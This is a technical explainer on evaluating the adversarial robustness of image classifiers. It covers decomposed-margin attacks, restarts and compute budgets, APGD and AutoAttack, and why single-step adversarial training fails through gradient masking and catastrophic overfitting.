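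The step size starts at 2ε in each stage and falls to zero along half a cosine wave. In the first stage, step k has size

$$\alpha_k = \varepsilon\left(1 + \cos\frac{(k-1)\,\pi}{20}\right)$$

With steps this large, the run that reached δ = 2 in the one-number example would move to −2 in its first step on the full margin, so the attack would succeed instead of stopping at 0.58. Large initial steps clearly helped in tests on four defences, and Ma and colleagues recommend starting with steps between 2ε and 3ε. They also tried first stages of 5 to 50 steps, and found that 20 worked best on three of the defences and 25 on the fourth.

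On Adv-Interp, leaving out the second stage lowered the success rate by 0.65 percentage points, and reversing the two stages lowered it by 2.01 points. Both drops are small compared with the 28-point gap between MD and ordinary PGD on this network, so most of the gain does not depend on the order.

The targeted version replaces $z_{\max}$ with the logit $z_t$ of a chosen class, and the attack targets each wrong class in turn. Each run maximises either $z_t$ or $-z_y$ for the first 20 steps, then $z_t - z_y$ for the rest. As written, the algorithm starts with $-z_y$ for every class in the first round and uses $z_t$ alone only in the second. Ma and colleagues report a total of 900 steps per CIFAR-10 image, which is enough for only one round, so it is unclear how often their attack raised a target's logit alone.

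### What it found on four defences

The gaps between PGD and MD were largest on the four defences where attacking $z_{\max}$ alone had worked so well. All are variants of adversarial training. Adv-Interp creates training examples by a form of interpolation and changes their labels. Feature Scattering creates them by spreading out the network's internal features. Sense stops altering a training image once its loss passes a threshold. Bilateral perturbs both the image and its label.

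The table shows accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set at ε = 8/255. PGD used cross-entropy, and ODI used the margin loss with output-diversified starts. FAB searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the DLR column shows results for APGD with the DLR loss.

| Defence | PGD | ODI | DLR | FAB | MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-Interp | 73.05% | 50.85% | 52.87% | 43.96% | 45.07% |
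| Feature Scattering | 69.35% | 44.89% | 51.82% | 43.78% | 42.16% |
| Sense | 60.61% | 46.32% | 50.54% | 42.24% | 39.91% |
| Bilateral | 61.20% | 44.73% | 46.36% | 43.79% | 39.39% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 47.23% | 46.85% | 45.94% | 44.70% |

Adv-Interp and Feature Scattering ranked first and second under PGD among the 20 CIFAR-10 networks in the 2023 version, but 12th and 17th under MD. Three of the four defences proved less robust than standard adversarial training, which lost only 0.62 points. All four had passed five standard checks for gradient masking.

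PGD and MD differed in step size as well as loss, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of splitting the loss. PGD's steps were 0.8/255, and MD's first step was 20 times as large. An attack with small steps may stay near the local maximum where it began, even with enough steps to cross the box several times.

Ma and colleagues also combined their losses with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. With the same number of iterations and samples, the two-stage losses raised SPSA's success rate from 24.8% to 40.3% on Adv-Interp, from 28.2% to 45.6% on Feature Scattering and from 37.9% to 48.8% on Sense. Together with the 20-step test of the separate terms, this result is good evidence that the choice of loss matters on these networks, separately from any benefit of large steps.

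With the same number of restarts and the same step size, ODI reduced Adv-Interp's accuracy by 22 points more than PGD did. The full margin loss from ordinary starts did no better than cross-entropy on this network (73.12%), so nearly all of ODI's advantage must come from its starts. A restart can therefore get past the imbalance if it first pushes the logits somewhere new, even if it weights them at random. Ma and colleagues found that ODI's two preparatory steps reduced the imbalance ratio but it then fluctuated, while MD kept it low for longer.

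### A hundred random restarts

Ma and colleagues tested whether more restarts and steps would be enough by running PGD on the four defences with 100 random restarts of 400 steps each, or 40,000 steps per image. The two versions of their study give different results for this test.

| Defence | PGD, 40 steps | 100 restarts, 2020 version | 100 restarts, 2023 version | MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-Interp | 72.48% | 70.70% | 71.64% | 45.07% |
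| Feature Scattering | 68.64% | 64.10% | 67.00% | 42.16% |
| Sense | 59.86% | 56.00% | 58.51% | 39.91% |
| Bilateral | 60.95% | 64.08% | 59.61% | 39.39% |

The 2020 figure for Bilateral is probably an error, because longer and more numerous runs should not leave accuracy three points higher. The test also reportedly used 1,000 images, and no whole number of correct answers out of 1,000 gives 64.08%. The 2023 version gives a more plausible 59.61%, but its text still describes Bilateral as the exception where accuracy did not fall. Three of the four figures in that version, including the 59.61%, are also impossible with 1,000 images, so the exact effect of the extra restarts is uncertain. These discrepancies are much too small to explain the gap of at least 16 points between the restarts and MD.

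If 100 random restarts all fail on an image, the 3/N rule implies that each run probably has less than about a 3% chance of success. On Adv-Interp, MD, which uses a different loss, fooled the network on roughly another quarter of the test images. For most of these, PGD must almost never find an adversarial example from a random start, even though one exists.

Momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, did not solve the problem either. On three of the four defences, PGD with momentum was weaker than plain PGD, leaving accuracy 0.8 to 2.6 points higher. Ma and colleagues suggest that momentum reinforces the dominant direction, but this does not explain the result on the fourth defence, Bilateral, where momentum lowered accuracy from 60.95% to 51.52%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that gradient masking hindered PGD, a momentum attack and APGD when they used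 cross-entropy on a small network, ResNet-20.

### New targets with the same loss

Targeting a different class on each restart changes the target-class term $z_t$ in the loss but keeps the true-class term $-z_y$. If the gradient of the true-class term dominates, all nine targeted runs may move in much the same direction. The targeted attacks in the 2023 version show how much this matters for each defence.

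| Defence | MultiTargeted | Targeted FAB | Targeted DLR | Targeted MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-Interp | 66.30% | 39.10% | 37.53% | 37.54% |
| Feature Scattering | 43.37% | 38.54% | 37.29% | 36.72% |
| Sense | 48.40% | 35.50% | 35.94% | 34.87% |
| Bilateral | 57.51% | 38.36% | 38.55% | 37.03% |
| Standard adversarial training | 44.67% | 45.29% | 44.52% | 44.49% |

On Adv-Interp, MultiTargeted was seven points better than PGD, while targeted DLR was almost 36 points better. MultiTargeted and targeted DLR both tried all nine wrong classes, so the choice of class cannot explain the difference. Targeted DLR may have done better because its denominator changes the direction of the gradient, or because its version of PGD begins with steps of 2ε, compared with 0.8/255 for MultiTargeted.

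On Feature Scattering, by contrast, MultiTargeted alone reduced accuracy from 69.35% to 43.37%, almost as low as untargeted MD did. Much of PGD's failure on that network therefore seems to come from moving toward the wrong class rather than from a conflict between the two terms. A large gap between PGD and MD does not by itself show which of these problems a network has.

### Label smoothing as a cause

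Adv-Interp, Feature Scattering and Bilateral all use label smoothing, which trains a network to give every wrong class some probability instead of giving it all to the true class. This encourages the network to give the wrong classes equal logits. Ma and colleagues argue that it also makes those logits less sensitive to the pixels, so the gradients of those logits shrink and the true class's gradient dominates.

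They tested this on a WideResNet-34-10, a common image network, with a smoothing parameter of 0.5. They trained it with and without smoothing, once on ordinary images and once adversarially. The two versions of the study report these accuracies:

| Training | PGD, 2020 | MD, 2020 | PGD, 2023 | MD, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, smoothed labels | 10.86% | 0.00% | 7.87% | 0.06% |
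| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% | 47.25% | 46.31% |
| Adversarial, smoothed labels | 51.15% | 44.54% | 48.67% | 46.60% |

Smoothing thus made a network with no real defence look slightly robust to PGD. It also raised the imbalance ratio, most of all in ordinary training. These results support the claim that smoothing can cause robustness to be overestimated, but they give weaker support for splitting the loss. In the 2023 version, an attack that used the undivided margin loss in MD's framework left the smoothed, ordinarily trained network with 0.13% accuracy, compared with 0.14% for DLR and 0.28% for ODI. The improvement over PGD's 7.87% therefore did not require splitting the loss, and MD's larger steps may have been enough.

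Decomposition did matter on the adversarially trained network with smoothed labels, where the undivided loss left 48.37% and MD reduced this to 46.60%. But it helped slightly more on the network without smoothing, from 48.47% to 46.31%, so label smoothing cannot be the only reason for the gain. Raising $z_{\max}$ alone was the weakest option on both adversarially trained networks, the reverse of its result on Adv-Interp and the other three defences.

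Smoothing does not account for the size of the largest gaps either. It produced a gap between PGD and MD of 6.6 points on the adversarially trained network in 2020 and 2.1 points in 2023, compared with 28 points on Adv-Interp. The altered labels or the methods of making training examples probably also contribute.

Ma and colleagues give a different reason for Sense's large gap. Sense stops altering a training image at a fixed loss, for instance when the true class's probability reaches 0.7, which may also push the network towards uniform scores for the wrong classes. They extend this account to two other defences. MMA stops altering an image as soon as the network misclassifies it. JARN-AT1 shapes the input gradients to resemble natural images, which may shrink the gradients of the wrong classes. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not isolate them in experiments as it did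 with smoothing.

### How much was new?

Ma and colleagues conclude that 11 of their 24 defences suffer from imbalanced gradients to some degree, because MD lowered their accuracy by over one point more than any other single attack did. This result depends on which attacks MD is compared with. Adv-Interp, the most dramatic case under PGD, is not among the 11 because FAB lowered its accuracy 1.11 points further than MD did. In the 2020 version, which didn't include FAB in the comparison, MD led by 5.78 points on the same network. Three of the 11 are ImageNet networks, where MD led by at most 1.5 points, a margin that a better step-size schedule could explain.

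AutoAttack already found nearly all the adversarial examples that PGD had missed. For comparison, Ma and colleagues built an ensemble by replacing AutoAttack's targeted DLR attack with targeted MD, and its black-box Square attack with untargeted MD.

| Defence | AutoAttack | MD ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-Interp | 36.46% | 36.55% |
| Feature Scattering | 36.65% | 36.25% |
| Sense | 34.19% | 33.84% |
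| Bilateral | 36.61% | 36.48% |
| Standard adversarial training | 44.45% | 44.45% |

The largest improvement on any of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks was 0.40 points, on Feature Scattering. Ma and colleagues report that their ensemble beat AutoAttack on 16 networks, but the correct number is 15. They count Adv-Interp, where AutoAttack was 0.09 points stronger but the reported difference has the wrong sign.

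They report that MD alone did better than AutoAttack on two ImageNet networks. On one of these, the vision transformer XCiT-S, accuracy was 40.26% under MD and 41.78% under AutoAttack. They took AutoAttack's results from a public leaderboard instead of running the two attacks side by side, so differences in set-up may have contributed to the gap.

The study's main contributions are therefore its explanation of why PGD fails on these defences and an attack that exploits it with fairly little compute. Untargeted MD still left accuracy 2.8 to 8.6 points higher than AutoAttack did on the four defences in the table. Also targeting each wrong class in turn reduced the gap to between 0.07 and 1.08 points.

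## How should a fixed computing budget be divided?

An attacker who can afford only a certain number of passes through a network has to choose between longer runs, more starting points and more target classes. For PGD, the unit of cost is one gradient evaluation, which takes a forward pass to compute the logits and a backward pass to compute the gradient. The most that an attack can spend on one image is

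$$\text{gradient evaluations} = \text{steps} \times \text{restarts} \times \text{targets}$$

where "restarts" means runs per target, and an attack without a fixed target counts as having one. The average cost is lower, because the attacker stops working on an image once the network misclassifies it. Preparatory steps like those of ODI also count.

### Three ways to spend 1,800 evaluations

On a ten-class problem, a budget of 1,800 evaluations allows 18 random restarts of 100 steps each, two 100-step runs targeting each of the nine wrong classes, or one run of 1,800 steps.

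Suppose only one wrong class can overtake the true one on a given image. Any of the 18 random restarts might reach it, but only two of the targeted runs aim at it. If a random restart succeeds with probability p and a run aimed at the right class succeeds with probability q, the random attack succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^{18}$ and the targeted attack with probability $1-(1-q)^2$, ignoring lucky successes by runs aimed at other classes. Targeting is better if q is higher than $1-(1-p)^9$.

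| Chance per random restart (p) | Chance that 18 restarts succeed | Targeting is better if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 5% | 60.3% | 37.0% |
| 20% | 98.2% | 86.6% |

If p is 5%, aiming at the right class has to make a run more than seven times as likely to succeed. That is realistic on a nearly linear network, where such a run may succeed from almost any start. It is less realistic on the larger MNIST networks, where Gowal and colleagues found that random restarts worked better than targeting.

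The single long run has to succeed more often than the middle column shows, which is possible only if 100 steps are too few. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps. The loss levelled off after a few steps unless the step size was extremely small, and very small steps did not give better final results. With a fixed step size, most of an 1,800-step run would therefore be wasted.

The public leaderboard for the TRADES network on CIFAR-10 allows a comparison between two attacks with the same total number of steps. An attack with 1,000 sign steps left 56.53% accuracy, while Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD, with 20 runs of 50 steps, left 54.05%. The two attacks were also tuned differently, so the restarts may account for only part of the gap.

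Dividing 1,800 evaluations equally among all targets is impractical on ImageNet, because each of the 999 wrong classes would get fewer than two steps. With a short list of targets, the number of evaluations does not depend on the number of classes, so nine targets with 100 steps each take 900 evaluations on any data set.

### Tuning before restarting

Gowal and colleagues say that more steps and more restarts are always better when computing power is unlimited, but that the best balance between them is unclear when it is limited. As a rule of thumb, they suggest choosing the optimiser, loss and step size with one run per image, then adding as many restarts as the computing budget allows.

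Their MNIST results support this order. The leaderboard for Mądry's network listed 89.62% accuracy after 50 PGD runs of 100 steps. Tuning alone lowered this by 0.59 points, and using 360 times as many steps lowered it by only another 0.82 points. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, however, tuning an attack with ten runs of 20 steps lowered accuracy by just 0.03 points.

A weakness of the rule is that the best settings for one run may not be the best for twenty. For instance, an evaluator who compared starting methods on a single run might reject ODI, because its advantage may appear only over several restarts. It is probably safer to tune the loss and step size with one run but compare starting methods over several.

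### How APGD sets its step size

Tuning also uses gradient evaluations, and Croce and Hein designed APGD to make it unnecessary. The user chooses only the number of steps. The first step size is 2ε, and each update combines three quarters of the ordinary PGD step with a quarter of the previous update.

APGD reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, they come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

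- The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss so far has not improved since then.

If the loss rose in only 16 of the first 22 steps, for instance, APGD halves the step size from 2ε to ε. After each halving, it continues from the image with the highest loss so far. This is a kind of restart within the run, but it refines the best result instead of exploring a new part of the box.

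The checkpoints scale with the length of the run, so a run of 1,000 steps takes 220 large steps before the first checkpoint. Its loss rises more slowly at first than in a shorter run but ends higher. An evaluator should therefore set the length in advance, because a long run stopped after 100 steps is likely to be a weaker attack than a run planned for 100.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks, using three step sizes for PGD, each with and without momentum. Every attack had five restarts of 100 steps. APGD did better than the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. Running all six versions to find the best took 3,000 gradient evaluations per image, while APGD took 500.

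### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs APGD once on the cross-entropy loss, then uses APGD with the targeted DLR loss to target the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. Its other two attacks, FAB and Square Attack, use different search methods.

FAB looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and succeeds if that change is within ε. As *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* describes it, each iteration works as follows:

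1. Treat the network as linear around the current image, which turns the boundary between the true class and another class into a flat surface.
2. Find the nearest point on that surface to the current image, and the nearest point to the original image.
3. Move to a weighted average of these two points, going slightly too far so as to cross the real boundary.
4. If the network now misclassifies the image, record it and move a tenth of the way back towards the original.

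If an iteration of FAB crosses the decision boundary at a distance of 0.040 from the original input, the next one starts at 0.036 and searches for a closer crossing. FAB has no step size, and multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change its result. AutoAttack uses a targeted version because the untargeted one needs the gradient of every logit at each iteration.

Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes a randomly chosen square of the image and keeps the change if the loss improves. It then repeats this, using smaller squares as the search goes on. Each attempt takes one forward pass.

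These differences make gradient evaluations a poor unit for comparing the parts, so the table counts forward and backward passes separately. It shows the maximum number of each that a part can use on one image.

| Part | Runs | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1 of 100 steps | 100 | 100 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 9 of 100 steps | 900 | 900 |
| FAB, targeted | 9 of 100 iterations | 1,827 | 900 |
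| Square Attack | 1 of 5,000 attempts | 5,000 | 0 |

The total is 9,727 passes, and Square Attack accounts for just over half of them. According to Xie and colleagues, AutoAttack often takes longer than training the network. Evaluators can save time by testing fewer images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images per network. At an accuracy near 50%, a sample of that size has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than many of the differences between attacks.

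### Why AutoAttack varies the target and the method

Croce and Hein tested whether targeting different classes is a better use of steps than random restarts. They compared five random restarts of APGD on the DLR loss with one run at each of nine target classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted runs reduced accuracy further on 35 of 36 networks, by up to 12.5 points. They used 900 steps and the random restarts used 500, but four more random restarts would rarely gain that much. On MNIST, the random restarts did better on six of nine networks despite having fewer steps.

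One reason to also vary the method is that any single attack can fail badly on some network. On a CIFAR-10 defence by Xiao and colleagues, which makes the network's output jump abruptly, FAB did not fool the network on any image. Accuracy was 32.34% after targeted APGD and 20.44% after Square Attack. Across all the networks, targeted APGD was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best of the four attacks, while the largest gaps for the other three were between 59 and 89 points.

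The other reason is that two attacks with similar success rates may fool the network on different images. On one of Wang and Zhang's networks, accuracy was 29.73% after targeted APGD and 29.10% after FAB, but 26.93% after all four attacks.

AutoAttack runs its attacks in a fixed order, and each attack receives only the images that the network still classifies correctly. Since one successful attack is enough to count an image as misclassified, the order hardly affects the final accuracy, but it does affect the amount of computation. The first APGD run takes at most 200 passes per image, whereas starting with Square Attack could take 5,000.

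AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the figure in the original paper for 48 of 49 networks without random components, and by more than ten points for 13 of them. The developers of the remaining network had attacked it with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 gradient evaluations per image. AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their result with at most 1,900 backward passes.

A fixed set of attacks can miss weaknesses that an attack designed for a specific defence would find. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences and concluded that no single strategy would have worked against all of them. They also concluded that nobody can automate such tailored attacks. Croce and Hein recommend their AutoAttack, which is a fixed set of attacks, as a minimal test.

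### Which parts are worth their cost?

In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, adding its parts one at a time. The table compares an adversarially trained WideResNet with a ResNet-18 that uses Xiao and colleagues' gradient-masking defence. "Passes" is the average number of forward and backward passes per image.

| Attacks used | WideResNet: success | WideResNet: passes | Masked ResNet: success | Masked ResNet: passes |
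|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% | 142 |
| + targeted APGD | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% | 629 |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% | 1,267 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% | 1,818 |

On the WideResNet, FAB and Square Attack used 78% of the passes and found nothing new. They found almost nothing new on two other adversarially trained networks. On the masked network, Square Attack raised the success rate by 11 points. Starting each attack from a random point instead of the original image made almost no difference to the final success rate on the three adversarially trained networks.

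Melis and colleagues therefore recommend using only the two APGD parts on ordinary robust networks, and the full set when an evaluator suspects masking. But the evaluator may have no reason to suspect masking. With APGD alone, the masked network would have seemed to withstand the attack on 24.4% of images instead of 13.5%.

The advice may not hold for other data sets either. Square Attack was the strongest component, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry's network to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for targeted APGD.

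A precaution that takes less compute would be to run Square Attack on a random sample of the surviving images. If it fails on all 100 images in a sample, then by the 3/N rule it would probably succeed on fewer than about 3% of the others. On the WideResNet, this would take about a seventh of the passes that Square Attack used.

### Dropping the hardest images

When each attack runs only on the images that survived the previous ones, the most robust images use the most computation. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* reports that AutoAttack used 51.2 million forward passes on 10,000 images to reduce one network's accuracy to 65.88%. Each surviving image takes up to 7,827 forward passes, so practically all of that computation was spent on images on which every attack failed.

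Adaptive Auto Attack, the method in that paper, stops attacking such images early. At the start of each run, it sorts the remaining images by margin loss and drops those with the lowest. The first run attacks every image for 25 steps, the second drops 10% and takes 30 steps, and the third drops 20% and takes 35. The runs grow to 50 steps, and the dropped share eventually rises to 97%. The method also uses its first run to find which starting directions tend to succeed.

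On nearly 50 networks, the attack used on average about a tenth of AutoAttack's forward passes and less than a fifth of its backward passes. It reduced every network's accuracy further than AutoAttack did, by about 0.1 percentage points on average. Much of the saving in forward passes comes from leaving out Square Attack.

Dropping images relies on the loss to identify the hard ones. The paper supports this with tests on five networks, counting an image as hard if the attack had failed on it after 2,000 steps. An image that is hard for this attack may be easy for another, so the test does not rule out mistakes on networks with misleading gradients. Even so, the method did slightly better than AutoAttack on Adv-Interp, Feature Scattering and Sense. It used about two thirds of AutoAttack's backward passes on these networks, a smaller saving than elsewhere.

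The learned directions helped most on some of these unusual networks. With five runs of 30 steps, they lowered accuracy by 2.51 points more than ODI's random directions on Adv-Interp, but by only 0.10 to 0.18 points more on seven of the 11 networks tested.

The paper also compares several attacks, each given 500 steps per image. Ordinary PGD used five uniform starts, the targeted attack used three target classes, and ODI used five diversified starts. ODI's preparatory steps were apparently in addition to the 500. The last column shows PGD with learned directions and dropped images.

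| CIFAR-10 defence | Uniform starts | Three targets | ODI starts | Learned directions, images dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLPE | 60.65% | 60.51% | 59.74% | 59.51% |
| Self-adaptive training | 54.29% | 54.08% | 53.49% | 53.23% |
| OAAT | 51.5% | 51.59% | 51.13% | 51.04% |
| Feature Scattering | 52.98% | 50.92% | 38.56% | 36.72% |

Targeting specific classes helped much less here than in Gowal and colleagues' tests, perhaps because the attack tried only three of the nine wrong classes. With a small budget, better starts helped more than targets did. The probability-margin attack and Al-Najjar and Jelasity's 2026 combination of losses showed that a better loss can also replace some of the targets.

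### AttackBench and the cost of a default setting

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each a combined 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 PGD steps. It scored the attacks on how small a change each needed to cause a misclassification. A score of 100% means an attack always matched the smallest change found by any of the attacks. Attacks with a fixed ε, like APGD, had to fit their search for the smallest ε that worked within the same budget.

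Targeted APGD came first under the $\ell_\infty$ bound on both CIFAR-10 (97.6%) and ImageNet (99.2%). No attack that came first in any category used a fixed step size. Ordinary APGD scored 97.5% on CIFAR-10, but the version in the ART software library scored only 77.5%. Under the $\ell_1$ bound, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, the original version scored 90.9% and the ART version about 26%.

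Cinà and colleagues trace the second gap to the number of random starts, which was five by default in ART and one in the original. The extra restarts used up the budget at one value of ε before the search could try smaller ones. An evaluator who tests only a single ε would not face this problem.

The choice of loss also seems to have made a large difference on ImageNet. The original APGD code, which used cross-entropy by default, scored 39.1% under the $\ell_\infty$ bound. The version in the AdvLib library used DLR and scored 97%. Other differences in the code may have contributed, but the top five attacks in that category were within 2.2 points of each other.

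## Why does training against a single gradient step fail?

FGSM takes a single gradient step, so it needs only one gradient evaluation, the fewest a gradient attack can use. Speed matters in adversarial training because every training image needs a new attack in each pass through the data. Each weight update takes two gradients with FGSM, one for the pixels and one for the weights, compared with eight for seven-step PGD. FGSM training can also look successful because it sharply lowers the error on FGSM images, as it did for Goodfellow and colleagues. But PGD can fool a network trained this way on every image.

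### A loss that bends where the step lands

Suppose an image can change in only two ways, by amounts a and b between −1 and 1. Let the loss, measured from its value at the original image, be

$$4a - 4a^2 + b$$

and let the classifier be wrong once this exceeds 1.5. At the original image the slope is 4 in the a direction and 1 in the b direction, so FGSM raises both to their limits and arrives at (1, 1). If the slopes were the same everywhere, the loss there would be 5. It is actually 4 − 4 + 1 = 1, and the attack fails.

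PGD with steps of 0.25 measures the slopes again after each step:

| Step | a | b | Loss | Slope in a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

The attack stops increasing a at 0.5, where the slope reaches zero, and succeeds on the third step.

Training on FGSM images lowers the loss only at the point that FGSM reaches. Suppose the loss began as 4a + b, which is 5 at (1, 1). Training could reduce the slopes, which would make the network more robust throughout the box. It could also add the term −4a², which lowers the loss at (1, 1) to 1 without changing the slopes at the original image. FGSM would then still move to (1, 1) and find a harmless image, even though the loss reaches 2 elsewhere in the box.

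### How a random first step exposed the masking

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) described two different solutions that a flexible enough network can reach when trained against a one-step attack. In the first, no allowed image has a high loss. In the second, a linear approximation fits the loss so badly that the attack finds an image whose loss is far below the maximum.

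They found the second outcome in an Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that other researchers had trained with changes of up to 16/256. The training attack, Step-LL, is a version of FGSM that targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Step-LL reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The trained network's gradients pointed in unhelpful directions. Cross-entropy gradients can also vanish when a network is very confident, but these were larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10).

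Attacks computed on a different network also suggested masking. The trained network misclassified 26.6% of Step-LL images computed using its own gradients, but 36.3% of those computed on an undefended Inception v4. An attacker who can see the trained network's gradients should normally do better than one who cannot.

Tramèr and colleagues then designed an attack that leaves the original image before it measures the slope. R+FGSM first moves every pixel by α in a random direction, and spends the rest of the allowance on a gradient step:

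$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(r) \qquad\qquad x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}(g')$$

Here r is random noise and g′ is the gradient of the loss at x′. The attack still needs only one gradient evaluation. In the example with a and b, a random step of 0.5 leads to one of four points. From (0.5, 0.5), the gradient step leads to (0.5, 1), where the loss is 2. The attack fails from the other three points. A single run therefore succeeds a quarter of the time, and at least one of ten restarts succeeds 94% of the time.

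The table shows error rates on 10,000 ImageNet images, with α = ε/2 and Step-LL in place of FGSM. Without an attack, all four networks had error rates between 19.6% and 22.0%.

| Network | One gradient step | Random step, then gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, one-step training | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
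| Inception ResNet v2, one-step training | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

On the trained Inception v3, the random step raised the error rate by 38 points, compared with 10 on the ordinary version. It also worked better than a second gradient step, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this network's local gradients were worse than random directions. That conclusion does not extend to the Inception ResNet, where two gradient steps worked better.

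Training on R+FGSM images did not solve the problem. An MNIST network trained this way classified over 90% of R+FGSM images correctly but only 18.0% of images from 20-step PGD. The proposed remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the attack images from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training cannot distort. This lowered the worst error of one Inception v3 network under attacks transferred from other networks from 40.8% to 33.4%. But R+Step-LL and iterative attacks on the network's own gradients worked about as well as before.

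### Training from random starts

A different random start gave much better results. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) drew the starting point uniformly from the whole box, took one gradient-sign step of 1.25ε and clipped the result. They compared uniform starts with R+FGSM training on MNIST at ε = 0.3, running each ten times. R+FGSM training gave an average robust accuracy of 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36 points between runs. Uniform starts with a step of ε gave an average of 86.21%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

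On CIFAR-10 they trained at ε = 8/255 and attacked each network with PGD, using 50 steps and ten restarts:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
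| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

Wong and colleagues describe their method as just as effective as PGD training. It matched the 45.8% robust accuracy of Mądry's published network, even under a stronger attack. However, PGD training with the same modern shortcuts was slower but scored 4.6 points higher.

An exact solver confirmed that one-step training can make small MNIST networks robust. For changes of up to 0.1, 96.8% of images had no adversarial example after one-step training, compared with 96.7% after PGD training. Running the solver on ImageNet was not feasible, but extra restarts found almost no additional adversarial examples there. Going from one PGD run to ten lowered accuracy from 43.46% to 43.43% at ε = 2/255, and from 30.28% to 30.18% at ε = 4/255.

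### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table come from a collapse during training that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network gains some robustness at first, then loses all of it within an epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the training images).

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse on a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10. Until about epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM. Then accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The latter is close to the clean accuracies in the table above, so FGSM was barely reducing accuracy by then. Someone who monitored training with FGSM alone would have seen a large improvement.

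A short PGD attack is enough to detect the collapse. Wong and colleagues ran five PGD steps on a single batch of training images and stopped training when accuracy suddenly dropped. Plain FGSM training then partly worked, reaching 38.86% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was 14 points lower because training ended too early.

They suspected that the training images were too uniform. FGSM always moves each pixel to the edge of its range, so the network is never trained on the images in between. After a collapse, PGD did tend to find perturbations in between, like the point a = 0.5 in the example.

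An experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion counts against this explanation. They ran ten-step PGD training but pushed every pixel of the finished attack image to the edge of its range, so this network was not trained on the images in between either. Its robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. The robustness came from using several steps to choose the corner of the box.

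### Why the random start helped

Their own explanation is that the random start shortens the perturbation. Consider a pixel with a positive gradient and a step of 1.25ε. If the random start is above −0.25ε, which happens 62.5% of the time, clipping leaves the pixel at the edge. Otherwise it ends somewhere between 0.25ε and ε. For a step of size α, the mean squared change per pixel is

$$-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}$$

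At α = 1.25ε, the root-mean-square perturbation per pixel is 0.89ε, or about 7/255 when ε is 8/255. The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance, so it is about a fifth smaller than for a perturbation of ε. At α = 2ε, every pixel reaches the edge from any start, so the random start no longer shortens the perturbation. Wong's training collapsed at this step size, 16/255.

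If step length is what matters, a shorter step without randomness should work as well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with plain FGSM steps of 7/255, stopping early where necessary. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for random starts and 36.35% for full FGSM steps.

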